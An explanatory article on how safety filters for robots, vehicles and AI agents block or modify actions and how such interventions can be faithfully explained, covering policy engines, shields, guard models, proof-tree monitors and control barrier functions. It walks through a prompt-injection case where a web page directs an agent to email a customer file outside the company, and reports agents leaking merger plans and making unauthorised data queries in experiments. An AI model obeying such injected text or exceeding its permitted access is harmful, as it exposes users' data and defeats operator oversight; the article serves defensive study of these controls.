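# Explaining why an autonomous system blocked or modified an action

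## What is a safety filter, and what is there to explain when it steps in?

A safety filter is a component that checks each action an autonomous system proposes before the system carries it out, then allows, changes or blocks it. Engineers fit these filters to aircraft, cars and robot arms, and more recently to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that read documents, run code and send messages on someone's behalf. The filter's decision on a proposed action is its verdict, and a verdict that changes or blocks the action is an intervention. An intervention usually leaves someone asking why, for example, an email was never sent or a robot arm stopped short. There are now many ways to answer such questions, and their reliability varies considerably.

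Some interventions need little explanation because the danger is obvious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Most interventions are less dramatic, and the danger that prompted them is harder to see.

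### The parts of a filter

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed the designs that control engineers use and found the same three parts in all of them. A monitor tests whether the proposed action is safe. A fallback is a course of action that would keep the system safe, such as braking. An intervention scheme determines what the system does when the proposed action fails the test.

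Let *x* be the filter's information about the situation, *u* the proposed action and Δ(*x*, *u*) the monitor's score. A score of zero or more must guarantee that the fallback could still keep the system from ever failing after *u* has run. Whenever the fallback's own action would score zero or more, the intervention scheme must let through only an action that also does. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback's action scores zero or more at the start, the system will stay safe whatever its planner proposes, provided the system behaves as modelled. The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to keep it available.

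*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives figures for a warehouse robot whose planner proposes to drive down an aisle at 1.2 metres per second. The robot would travel 0.30 metres in the 0.25 seconds it needs to sense and react, then another 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. Something blocks the view, so the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, and the command fails the monitor's check. The filter can then switch to the fallback and brake, or look for the nearest command that passes, which on these figures is a speed of about 1.04 metres per second.

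When the filter intervenes, the robot has hit nothing, and there may be nothing in the hidden part of the aisle. Filters typically intervene before any failure has occurred. Hsu and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep avoiding failure. A drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away is still in the constraint set because it has not crashed yet, but it has already left the safe set. A filter has to act at the edge of the safe set, while the system can still avoid failure. The reason for an intervention is therefore often a predicted event that the intervention prevents, so the person asking for the reason cannot check it by looking.

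*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the three-part definition to agents built on language models and observes that most existing guardrails have only one of the three parts, the monitor. When the monitor flags an action, the agent refuses to act. Refusing to send an email is usually harmless because it leaves things as they were, but refusing to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at speed can cause a crash.

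### Four kinds of filter

The easiest kind of safety filter to describe is a written policy that a program checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. Before an agent's action runs, FORGE collects facts about it, including which earlier messages and files may have influenced it, and derives everything that follows from those facts and the rules. If a denial follows, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule would allow it. If neither a denial nor a permission follows, it applies a default. The cloud company AWS sells a similar service. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and their tools and evaluates each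 request against the customer's policies. The rules are kept outside the agent's code, and AWS considers it an advantage that an auditor can verify them independently of that code.

Controllers that minimally change a command come from robotics and vehicle control. They choose the command closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the safety condition. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compare this with switching to a fallback. Switching leaves the planner free for as long as possible, but it can make the machine jerk back and forth if the planner keeps steering towards the safety boundary. Minimal changes are smoother but can be very frequent. In tests of a humanoid robot that operates electrical switches under human control, *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that the filter altered the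 operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles in one arrangement of the equipment and 26.78% in another. Filtering and sending a command took under six milliseconds on average. No operator could read a reason for each change at that rate, so an explanation has to cover a period of behaviour or answer a question about one moment afterwards.

A shield lists in advance which actions are permitted in each state. To compute one, an engineer needs a model of the environment that gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability that the system breaks its safety requirement within a fixed number of steps after taking it, assuming it takes the safest available action at every later step. The shield permits the actions whose risk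 is no higher than a threshold chosen by the user. If every action exceeds the threshold, it permits only the least risky one. The result is typically a very large lookup table. The table may show that braking is permitted in a given state and accelerating is not, but it doesn't contain the reasons.

Guard models are learned models, usually language models, that judge whether content or an action is safe. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each tool call for signs of mass deletion, data theft or malicious code. It blocks risky calls, and the agent has to find another approach, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that auto mode is now the default. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier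 also blocks actions that appear to come from hostile content the agent has read. A guard model can weigh circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw, but it has no rule that an outsider could look up afterwards. If it gives a rationale, the text offered as the reason for its verdict is also the output of a language model.

Real systems mix these kinds. FORGE policies, for example, can call a classifier to establish a fact that a rule needs. The explanation may then state the rule exactly but still depend on a judgement by the classifier that nobody can trace.

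### A blocked email and the questions it raises

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to look up a supplier's terms on the web and then update a customer's record. The web page contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to send the customer file to an address outside the company. The agent reads the page, opens the customer file and proposes emailing it to that address. The safety filter blocks the email.

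This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini a document with hidden instructions disguised as a compliance audit. When the agent's only protection was a written warning against leaking data, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE in place, it sent them in none. One of the policies they tested would also stop the office agent. It denies an email when three conditions all hold: the recipient is external, untrusted input has influenced the email, and sensitive data has flowed into it.

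A rule attribution identifies which rule was responsible, in this case the one just described. That is enough to find the rule in the policy and argue about whether it is a good one, but the employee may still not know what to do next.

One can ask which inputs made the action look risky, in this case the web page, the customer file and the outside address. The written rule required all three, so none mattered more than the others. With a guard model that produces a risk score, some inputs may raise the score much more than others, and a risk-contributor report tries to measure by how much.

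A separate question is what the filter would have allowed. It would have let the agent send the file to a colleague, or write to the outside address before it had opened either the web page or the file. These are counterfactuals about the verdict, and anyone who knows the rule and the facts can work them out.

A written rule can't show what would have happened if the blocked email had been sent, because it contains no prediction about who owns the address or what they would do with the file. Somebody would have to find out whose address it was. A shield can better answer such counterfactual questions because its model of the environment covers the consequences of actions. Rieder and colleagues give the example of a vehicle at position 3 with an object at position 7. The shield forbids the vehicle to keep its speed because the distance is under 5 metres, and above 5 metres it would have allowed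 it. Had the vehicle kept its speed, it would next have been at position 5, from where even braking would have ended in a collision within two steps. All of this comes from the model that produced the verdict.

### Faithful, plausible and post hoc

Suppose the employee receives this message: "The email was blocked because the attachment may contain malware." This explanation is false, since no part of the rule concerns malware, but it sounds reasonable and many people would accept it.

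*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its result. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the reader acts on it. They also show that a useful explanation need not be faithful. In their example, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever a model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests.

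A post hoc explanation is produced after the verdict by a process that took no part in reaching it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is mainly concerned with explanations that come from a second model, built to imitate a first model that nobody can read. The imitation can predict the original's results well and still misrepresent how it reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The same could happen with an email filter. If most of the outside addresses in a company's log belong to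 free webmail services, a model fitted to the log might suggest that the filter blocks webmail, when the filter checks only whether the address is outside the company.

Rudin goes further and says that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", since a completely faithful explanation would be the original model itself. This is a good argument against an imitation meant to cover every possible input. It has less force against an explanation of a single verdict, which can leave out nearly everything the filter might have done in other cases and still be right about this one. An auditor who works through the stored facts and the text of the rule by hand a month later is giving a post hoc explanation by any definition, but the explanation is true if the filter used those facts and that rule. A language model that sees only the blocked email might also guess the right rule, but its guess, however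 well it reads, gives no reason to expect the right answer, as the auditor's method does.

An account also isn't faithful just because it comes from inside the system. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They also want faithfulness to be assessed in degrees, and for particular tasks or even particular inputs. This seems right for safety filters, because an explanation method might be reliable for one kind of block and unreliable for another.

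### What an explanation can be true of

"The email was blocked because a malicious web page influenced it." Whether this is true depends on what it is about.

The sentence may be about the filter's computation, the steps from inputs to verdict. Then it is true if the rule tested for untrusted influence and the denial depended on the result. It may instead be about the filter's model of the world, the labels, maps and estimates that the computation uses. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and it deliberately errs on the side of recording too many links. So the graph can connect the email to the web page even if the agent ignored the page and would have sent the file anyway. Lastly, the sentence may be about the world, in which case it is true only if the page was malicious and swayed the agent. The filter cannot determine that. It had a label for untrusted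 content, but plenty of untrusted web pages are harmless.

The gap between a filter's model and the world is a common problem in robotics. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. In one test in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, the filter received an old map after the electrical panel had moved. If such a filter stops the arm and explains that the tool was too close to the wrong switch, the explanation may accurately describe the filter's computation even though the switch is somewhere else. Hobbs and colleagues similarly note that guarantees no longer hold once the real system differs enough from the model behind them.

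An explanation can also cite a true fact that played no part in the filter's decision. The outside address may in fact belong to a known thief, which would be an excellent reason to block the email. But if no rule checked a list of thieves, that is not why the filter blocked it.

Researchers face a related choice when they divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, a way of sharing the gains of a joint effort that comes from game theory. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two versions. One, "true to the model", credits only the inputs that the model uses, while the other, "true to the data", also credits unused inputs that are correlated with those. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither is better in general and that the choice depends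 on the application. The first version normally suits a blocked action, since the question is what this filter did. Someone studying what dangerous emails have in common might reasonably prefer the second.

### Who is asking

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. A person's job title alone doesn't determine what explanation they need. Model builders need detail about individual cases to debug a model, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) notes that auditors might want the same detail but have less technical knowledge.

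The operator who runs the system needs to know what triggered the filter and whether its information about the situation was correct, in order to decide whether to accept the verdict, override it or repair something. The person affected, such as an employee whose email was not sent, needs the real reason for the block and a permitted way to get the work done. An auditor needs an accurate record of the rule and the facts as they stood at the time, so that someone else can reproduce the verdict. The blocked agent receives its explanation as denial feedback, a message returned in place of the result it expected. The message needs to include enough information for the agent to finish the legitimate part of the task without showing it how to get around the filter.

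## Which written rule stopped the action?

A program that checks actions against written rules has to work out which rules an action breaks before blocking it. It can record that work and return it as the explanation, so no second model is needed to infer the reason afterwards. This explanation can still mislead people, because the action may have broken several rules or none, and the program may have applied the rules to false facts.

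### From a Datalog rule to a block message

A Datalog rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions, and the engine draws the conclusion whenever all the conditions hold. In FORGE, the rule that would stop the office agent's email concludes `Deny(a)` for an action *a* if `ExternalSend(a)`, `Tainted(a)` and `HasSecret(a)` all hold. The address alone shows whether the email is going outside the company. The labels `Tainted` and `HasSecret` come from further rules. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on another tainted event. This definition is recursive, so the label spreads along a chain of messages and files of any length. `HasSecret` spreads from sensitive files in the same way.

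Palumbo and colleagues describe how FORGE handles an action that an agent proposes. FORGE suspends the call, finds the message in which the agent asked for it, and waits until its graph of the session includes everything that could have influenced that message. Of the facts it then collects, five matter for the office email: the email is going to an outside recipient, the web page is untrusted, the customer file is sensitive, the email depends on the page, and the email depends on the file. From these the engine derives that the email is tainted and carries sensitive data, so FORGE never releases the call and returns a denial trace or a message to the agent. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

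The trace is faithful by construction because it leads from the facts to the verdict through the same rules that FORGE enforces. Anyone with the policy can test this: if they give the engine only those five facts, it will derive the same denial. Datalog suits this kind of check because evaluation always finishes, and the same facts and rules always give the same result.

FORGE's refusal message for this rule, that the action "would exfiltrate sensitive data influenced by untrusted input", overstates what the rule establishes. FORGE treats a language model's output as depending on everything in the history the model received. Once the office agent has read the web page and the customer file, even a two-line note thanking the supplier would get the same refusal message. A more accurate message would be that the email is going outside the company and that the agent has already read both untrusted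 and sensitive material.

More specific rules allow more specific explanations. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The first, stricter policy blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. The second checked where each part of the action came from, and required a destination to come from the user's request or another trusted source. Under the first policy, the explanation for blocking the office email would be that the agent's history contained untrusted content. Under the second, it would be that the address came from neither the user nor the company's records, and an investigator would learn much more from that. The agent also finished 62.5% of ordinary tasks under the second policy, compared with 33.2% under the first and 83.7% with neither.

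### Two rules, one blocked email

Suppose the company replaces its combined rule with two simpler ones. A confidentiality rule forbids sending confidential data to outside recipients. A confirmation rule forbids any action that untrusted content has prompted unless the user confirms it. In Datalog they might look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
Deny(a) :- Tainted(a), not Confirmed(a).
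```

The office agent's email violates both the confidentiality rule and the confirmation rule. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If either rule were deleted, the other would still block the email. By this test neither rule caused the block, which can't be right. Philosophers call this kind of case overdetermination.

A definition of causation by Joseph Halpern gives a better answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) states the definition, then adapts it to systems with clocks. A cause is a set of conditions that actually held, such that changing all of them could have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding other things at their actual values. No smaller part of the set can meet this test. For the email, the cause is the pair of violations, and each is only part of it.

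The answer changes if the engine stops at the first violation it finds. Finkbeiner and colleagues recall a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so Suzy's throw alone counts as the cause. Similarly, if the engine checks confidentiality first and stops there, the confirmation rule never produces a denial, so the confidentiality rule alone causes the block. This correctly describes the engine's computation, but an employee who acted on it would remove the confidential data, try again and be blocked by the confirmation rule.

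FORGE derives everything it can before it checks for a denial, so neither rule prevents the other from applying. But `Deny(a)` is the same fact whether one rule produced it or five did, so anyone writing a complete attribution has to check whether each denial rule's conditions held.

### Violated sets, repairs and cores

Reporting minimal violated sets and minimal repairs is often more useful than reporting "the cause", because they are more precise. A minimal violated set is a set of rules that would block the action on their own, but would not if any one of them were removed. The email has two such sets, each containing one rule. A minimal repair is a change that would lift the block and includes nothing unnecessary. If the change is to the rules, the only minimal repair for the email is to remove both. The two ideas are closely related because every repair has to break every violated set.

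Employees usually can't delete company rules, so they need repairs that change the facts instead. Each of the two rules has two conditions, and a repair must make one condition false in each rule. That gives four minimal repairs. The agent can change the recipient or leave out the confidential data, and in either case it must also get the user's confirmation or start again without the web page. A repair isn't necessarily a good idea, since relabelling the customer file as public would also satisfy the confidentiality rule.

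Unsatisfiable cores come from constraint solvers, programs that search for a way to meet a list of requirements. If there is none, many solvers can return a core, which is a subset of the requirements that cannot all hold together. For the email, the requirements would be the rules, the facts and the demand that the email be sent. One minimal core consists of the confidentiality rule, the outside address, the confidential data and the demand to send. Another consists of the confirmation rule, the untrusted influence, the missing confirmation and the demand to send. A solver typically returns only one core, and which one depends on how it searched. That core is a real reason for the block, but a reader could easily mistake it for the only reason.

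Cores are most useful when no single rule forbids anything. Suppose a hospital robot must carry a blood sample 90 metres within 60 seconds, and must not go faster than one metre per second. It could obey either rule alone, but not both. This is the reverse of the email, as the table shows.

| What to report | Blocked email | Impossible delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Rules whose removal alone lifts the block | None | The deadline, and also the speed limit |
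| Minimal violated sets | The confidentiality rule; the confirmation rule | The deadline and speed limit together |
| Minimal repairs to the rules | Remove both | Relax the deadline, or relax the speed limit |
| A solver's minimal core | One of the two rules, with its facts | Both rules, with the distance |

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for cases like the delivery. The system translates a user's English instructions into logic and tries to construct a controller that will carry them out whatever happens in the robot's surroundings. If no such controller exists, it identifies the instructions responsible and explains the problem in English. It distinguishes instructions that contradict one another from instructions that the surroundings could prevent the robot from carrying out, for example because somebody might never open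 a door. Users need to know which problem they have because they can fix a contradiction only by giving up an instruction, but may be able to fix the other problem by telling the system that somebody will open the door.

### When no permission applied

Many policies forbid everything they do not expressly permit. Palumbo and colleagues tested one on a group of agents that assess the side effects of drugs. One agent could look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration only if it was acting for a user with the right role and a supervisor had approved the access. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When FORGE was used, it blocked all 40 that they attempted.

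No rule forbade those queries. They were blocked because no permission applied, so a report that named a prohibition would be wrong. "No permission applied" isn't much help by itself, so a good report also lists the conditions that failed for each permission. That is easy when there is only one permission. In FORGE, the agent received a message that the request was unauthorised and that it should call the registration tool until it had approval. The agents did so and reached the right answer in all 15 trials. If a policy contains hundreds of permissions, someone has to choose which of those that nearly applied are worth showing. That requires guessing what the agent was trying to do, which played no part in the decision to block the query.

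An author can also write the same policy as a prohibition that denies any query without approval. The system would reach the same verdicts, but the report could now name a rule. Whether an explanation cites a broken rule or a missing permission may therefore depend only on how the author wrote the policy.

Either way, the explanation depends on something being absent, which is hard to establish. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so "no approval" means that the engine found no approval in the facts it had. In the drug study, each approval covered only one session, so someone who remembered an earlier approval might reasonably think the message was wrong. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with radio recordings in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*. If their monitor reports that a pilot had no authorisation,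 the controller may have given it before the recording began.

Heinzl and Nissl (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of intrusion detection, that a late but true record can undo a conclusion that depends on something not having happened, but not one that depends only on things that happened. If the log of an approval arrives a minute late, the denial followed correctly from the records available at the time, but the explanation "nobody approved this" is false.

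### Rules about order and deadlines

Some rules concern the order of events. In one of FORGE's tests, a programming agent could publish code only if a security scan had run after all recent edits. Rules like this can become complicated, and it may not be obvious from the log why an action violated one.

Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "since", "until" and "within three seconds" to ordinary logic. A standard monitor reads a stream of events and reports only whether they satisfy the rule at each moment. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, presents Explanator2, a monitor that returns a proof tree instead. The verdict is at the root, each branch gives the reasons for the step above it, and the leaves are events that did or did not occur. The paper proves that a tree showing a violation exists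 exactly when the events violate the rule.

One of their examples follows a pattern that might apply to a robot that must send a signal at least every three seconds during a job. The job starts at second 56 and ends at second 61, and the robot sends nothing in between. The monitor reports a violation at second 61. The tree shows that the job started at second 56 and ended at second 61, with no signal or new start from second 58 through second 61.

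Explanator2 always returns the smallest possible tree, because small trees tend to be easier to understand, but the smallest tree is not always the most informative. The robot's silence had already lasted too long at second 60, but a tree that used this fact would need an extra leaf. There may also be more than one smallest tree. In another example, the rule needs events *b* and *c* to occur together, and both are missing at the relevant moments. One smallest tree uses the absence of *b*, and another uses the absence of *c*. The reader sees only one tree and may conclude that the other event was not a problem.

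Many rules also involve particular people, files or accounts. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel) extends the method to such rules in a tool called WhyMon. In the paper's example, an author may publish a file only if one of the author's current managers approved it within the previous seven days. On day 10, Charlie publishes file 152. Somebody had approved that file on day 0, which was too early. The tree shows that Charlie published the file and that no possible manager approved it at any recorded moment in the seven-day window. WhyMon groups all the values that have the same proof, so it doesn't need a separate branch for every possible manager.

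One bad publication is enough to prove that the rule was broken, so the tree contains only that one. Two others happened on the same day, when Alice and Charlie each published file 163, which Merlin had approved on day 4. Merlin had never managed Alice, and stopped managing Charlie that same day. Someone who dealt only with the violation in the tree would miss these two. WhyMon can find them if the rule leaves the author and the file open, because it then explains every combination of author and file.

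Monitors are complicated programs, and a bug could produce both a wrong verdict and a wrong explanation. *WHYMON*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, describes a mode that sends each explanation to a separate checker, which confirms that every step in the tree applies the logic correctly and agrees with the recorded events. The researchers proved the checker correct with Isabelle, a program for writing and verifying mathematical proofs. A user of this mode can rely on an explanation without trusting the monitor that produced it, a stronger assurance than most explanation methods offer.

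In a test, WhyMon checked login records that contained a known account takeover. Companies usually detect takeovers with a statistical risk score, and it can take a long time to work out why a particular login scored badly. WhyMon instead used a written rule about users who appear to change country too quickly. The account had logged in from Norway about four minutes before someone tried to log in from Romania. Someone using WhyMon can trace the verdict back to such events by clicking through the tree that explains it.

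A safety filter can use this approach only for rules about the past, like the one on approvals, because it has to decide before the action runs. A rule that a pilot must repeat an instruction within 30 seconds cannot be broken until the 30 seconds are up. The air traffic monitor counts such a rule as violated only after the deadline passes, when there may be no action left to block.

Proof trees also don't show what should have gone differently. Finkbeiner and colleagues look for this by comparing what happened with what a model of the system allows. In their example, two components must never be in a critical state at the same time, as if two robots shared a narrow doorway that each takes exactly three seconds to pass through. Suppose one robot enters at second 1 and the other at second 2. A proof tree would only need to show that both were in the doorway at second 2. The counterfactual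 analysis finds four separate causes: each robot's decision to enter and each robot's failure to wait longer.

The simple test of removing one thing at a time misses one of these causes, the first robot's entry into the doorway. If that robot had done something else at second 1, then in the model its next action, at second 4, would have taken it into the doorway while the other robot was still there, although that action was supposed to take it out. Halpern's definition allows the analysis to hold fixed where the later action actually led, and it then identifies the first robot's entry as a cause. Besides the log and the rule, someone has to supply a model of everything the robots could have done, and the causes identified are only as reliable as that model.

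### Where the rule's facts come from

The confidentiality rule blocked the office email because the customer file had a "confidential" label. A records manager or a learned classifier may have applied that label. If a classifier had mistaken a public price list for a customer file, the report would still name the right rule and cite the label that triggered it, but the real reason for the block would be the classifier's mistake, which no one could find by reading the rule.

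Palumbo and colleagues combined a written rule with a language model's judgement for a personal assistant that answered a manager's questions about its owner's availability. The rule prohibited giving reasons for any absence, and the language model judged whether a reply did so. FORGE blocked the first reply, which mentioned doctor's appointments and a dinner with parents, but allowed the second, which gave only the times. A trace of the block can show only that the language model's output was yes, not how close the decision was. Datalog conditions are either true or false, so a classifier's score has to be converted to one of those values before a rule can use it. A file that barely counted as confidential then looks the same in the trace as one that clearly did.

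Even a condition that doesn't use a classifier may mean less than its name suggests. In the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for FORGE, a condition called `UserConfirmed` holds if the customer has confirmed anything earlier in the conversation, even a different booking. A reader who sees that name in a trace would probably assume that the customer had agreed to this change. The trace accurately records the computation, but the reader needs the condition's definition to understand it.

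The rule may also differ from the policy it came from. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and tested each version on 15 customer conversations. Eight of the 75 conversations failed, seven of them on a single task where the translated rules blocked a cancellation they should have allowed. The airline required a special reason for cancelling only when the customer was relying on travel insurance, but a faulty translation always required one. The program that looked for reasons also failed to recognise the customer's wording. The explanation "no valid reason given" would have matched the translated rule but misrepresented the airline's policy.

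Earlier checks hadn't caught the error. All five translations had agreed with a language-model judge on every decision recorded during development. In the recorded conversations for the faulty translation, the judge had labeled all three attempted cancellations improper, so even a rule forbidding all cancellations would have passed.

Luvini and colleagues measured how much an air traffic monitor's verdicts depend on the facts it is given. The monitor reports which duty a pilot or controller failed to meet and which observations support that finding. Its rules gave the right verdict in all 1,495 artificial test situations, which were made by altering real events, for example by removing a required reply. For real radio traffic, a language model first had to turn the speech into facts. On three hours of traffic containing 12 violations, the same rules produced F1 scores from 0.36 to 0.85, depending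 on the language model. The F1 score combines missed violations and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. Even with the best model, about a fifth of the reported violations were false, and each false report included a named duty and supporting observations, like the true ones.

Heinzl and Nissl help explain this result by separating four kinds of guarantee: the rule has an exact definition, the program applies that definition correctly, someone can independently check a single result, and the result matches what really happened. They give WhyMon's proof trees as an example of the third. The first three do not ensure the fourth, because formal reasoning cannot establish whether its input is true or complete. FORGE's guarantee likewise assumes that it intercepts every relevant action and that its facts describe events accurately.

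A rule attribution can at least show which parts of it are uncertain, if the trace records whether each fact came from a person, a sensor, a log or a learned model. The employee with the blocked email can then see that the rule was clear and that a classifier labeled the file confidential. The dispute is then about whether the file was really confidential, which rereading the policy won't settle.

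## Why was the command changed, and how much did each constraint change it?

A robot's filter often replaces the proposed command with a slightly different one, whereas a written rule can only block an email or let it through. People may then ask which constraints changed the command and by how much. Many of these filters use a control barrier function. Their optimisation assigns a number to each constraint, and these numbers can be used to explain the change, but they are easy to misread.

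### From a safe set to a permitted command

A control barrier function, written *h*, gives every state of the system a score, and the safe set contains the states that score zero or more. For a robot rolling towards a wall, *h* could be the distance left before it reaches a safety margin. The filter doesn't wait for *h* to reach zero. At every moment it requires that

```
rate of change of h  ≥  −k × h
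```

where *k* is a positive number called the gain. The robot's distance shrinks at the speed it is travelling, so this barrier condition limits its speed to *k* times the distance left. With a gain of 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second when 1 metre is left, at 0.2 when 0.2 metres are left, and not at all once it reaches the margin. Gao and colleagues list what the safety guarantee depends on: the system must start in the safe set, the barrier and the model must be valid, the timing must be consistent, and a permitted command must exist.

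"The robot slowed down because it was near the wall" is only part of the reason, because with a gain of 2, the same robot in the same place could have gone twice as fast. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, note that an operator may want earlier and stronger interventions near pedestrians than near fixed obstacles. Somebody has to choose the gains, and a full explanation includes them.

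In many machines the command has a linear effect on the rate of change of *h*, so each barrier condition becomes a linear limit on the command. Let *p* be the proposed command and *u* the command that the filter returns. Constraint *i* has a direction **a**ᵢ and a limit *b*ᵢ, both of which depend on the current state. The filter solves this problem at every control step:

```
minimise     ½ |u − p|²
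subject to   aᵢ · u ≤ bᵢ   for every constraint i
```

A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic program. The solution is the permitted command nearest to the proposed one.

### One term for each active constraint

Optimisation theory attaches a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ, a number that is never negative, to each constraint. It then adds to the cost each multiplier times the amount by which *u* exceeds that constraint's limit. At the solution, the derivative of this total with respect to *u* is zero:

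```
u − p + λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … = 0
```

Rearranging gives the correction, which is the difference between the returned and proposed commands:

```
u − p = −(λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + …)
```

The multipliers must also satisfy λᵢ(**a**ᵢ · *u* − *b*ᵢ) = 0, so a constraint's multiplier is zero unless the constraint is active, meaning that the returned command meets it exactly. The correction is therefore the sum of each active constraint's multiplier times its direction.

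All of this is textbook optimisation theory. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, use it to write a direct formula for the filter's command with any number of constraints. They wanted to avoid running a solver at every step, which can be slow and is hard to certify for aircraft. With their formula, the filter calculates the command from the multipliers, so the multipliers help produce the command rather than explain it afterwards. Even if a filter finds its command another way, anyone with the proposed command, the constraints and the multipliers can check that the terms add up to the correction.

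The correction can be divided among the active constraints in only one way if their directions are linearly independent, a condition that Mestres and colleagues assume. This condition fails when, for example, two sensors detect the same wall and each adds an identical constraint. Any division of the multiplier between the two constraints then satisfies the equations, so a solver might attribute the whole correction to either sensor.

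### Two constraints with equal multipliers

Suppose a robot's command is a velocity, with *x* metres per second to the east and *y* to the north. A wall to the east imposes the constraint *x* ≤ 1, and a shelf set diagonally across the north-east corner imposes *x* + *y* ≤ 1.5. The planner proposes (2, 1), which breaks both. The filter returns (1, 0.5), where both constraints are active. The wall's direction is (1, 0) and the shelf's is (1, 1), so the correction is

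```
(1, 0.5) − (2, 1) = (−1, −0.5) = −0.5 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1)
```

The wall and the shelf both have a multiplier of 0.5, but removing the wall constraint gives a different result from removing the shelf constraint. The objective value of the correction, half the squared change, is ½(1² + 0.5²) = 0.625.

| | Wall | Shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the correction | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
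| Command if this constraint is dropped | (1.25, 0.25) | (1, 1) |
| Cost if this constraint is dropped | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| Cost saved | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

Dropping the shelf constraint lowers the cost by twice as much as dropping the wall constraint. The multipliers don't show this because each is only the rate at which the cost starts to fall when that limit is loosened slightly. As the wall's limit rises from 1, its multiplier falls steadily and reaches zero at 1.25, after which loosening the limit further doesn't lower the cost. The shelf's multiplier reaches zero only when its limit has risen from 1.5 to 2, so the cost keeps falling over twice as wide a range.

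The two savings add up to only 0.1875, out of a total cost of 0.625, because either constraint alone would have forced most of the change. Similarly, either of two rules could have blocked the office email. Shapley values are one way to divide the rest between the constraints.

The contributions also do not predict what would happen without a constraint. Removing the shelf's contribution from the sum would give a command of (1.5, 1), but a filter without the shelf constraint returns (1, 1) because the wall still limits *x* and its multiplier rises to 1.

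Multipliers also depend on how an engineer writes the constraint. If the engineer rewrites *x* + *y* ≤ 1.5 as 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 3, the constraint permits the same commands and makes the same contribution to the correction, but its direction becomes (2, 2) and its multiplier becomes 0.25. A report that ranked constraints by multiplier would now put the wall ahead of the shelf, although the robot and the room had not changed. It is therefore better to report contributions.

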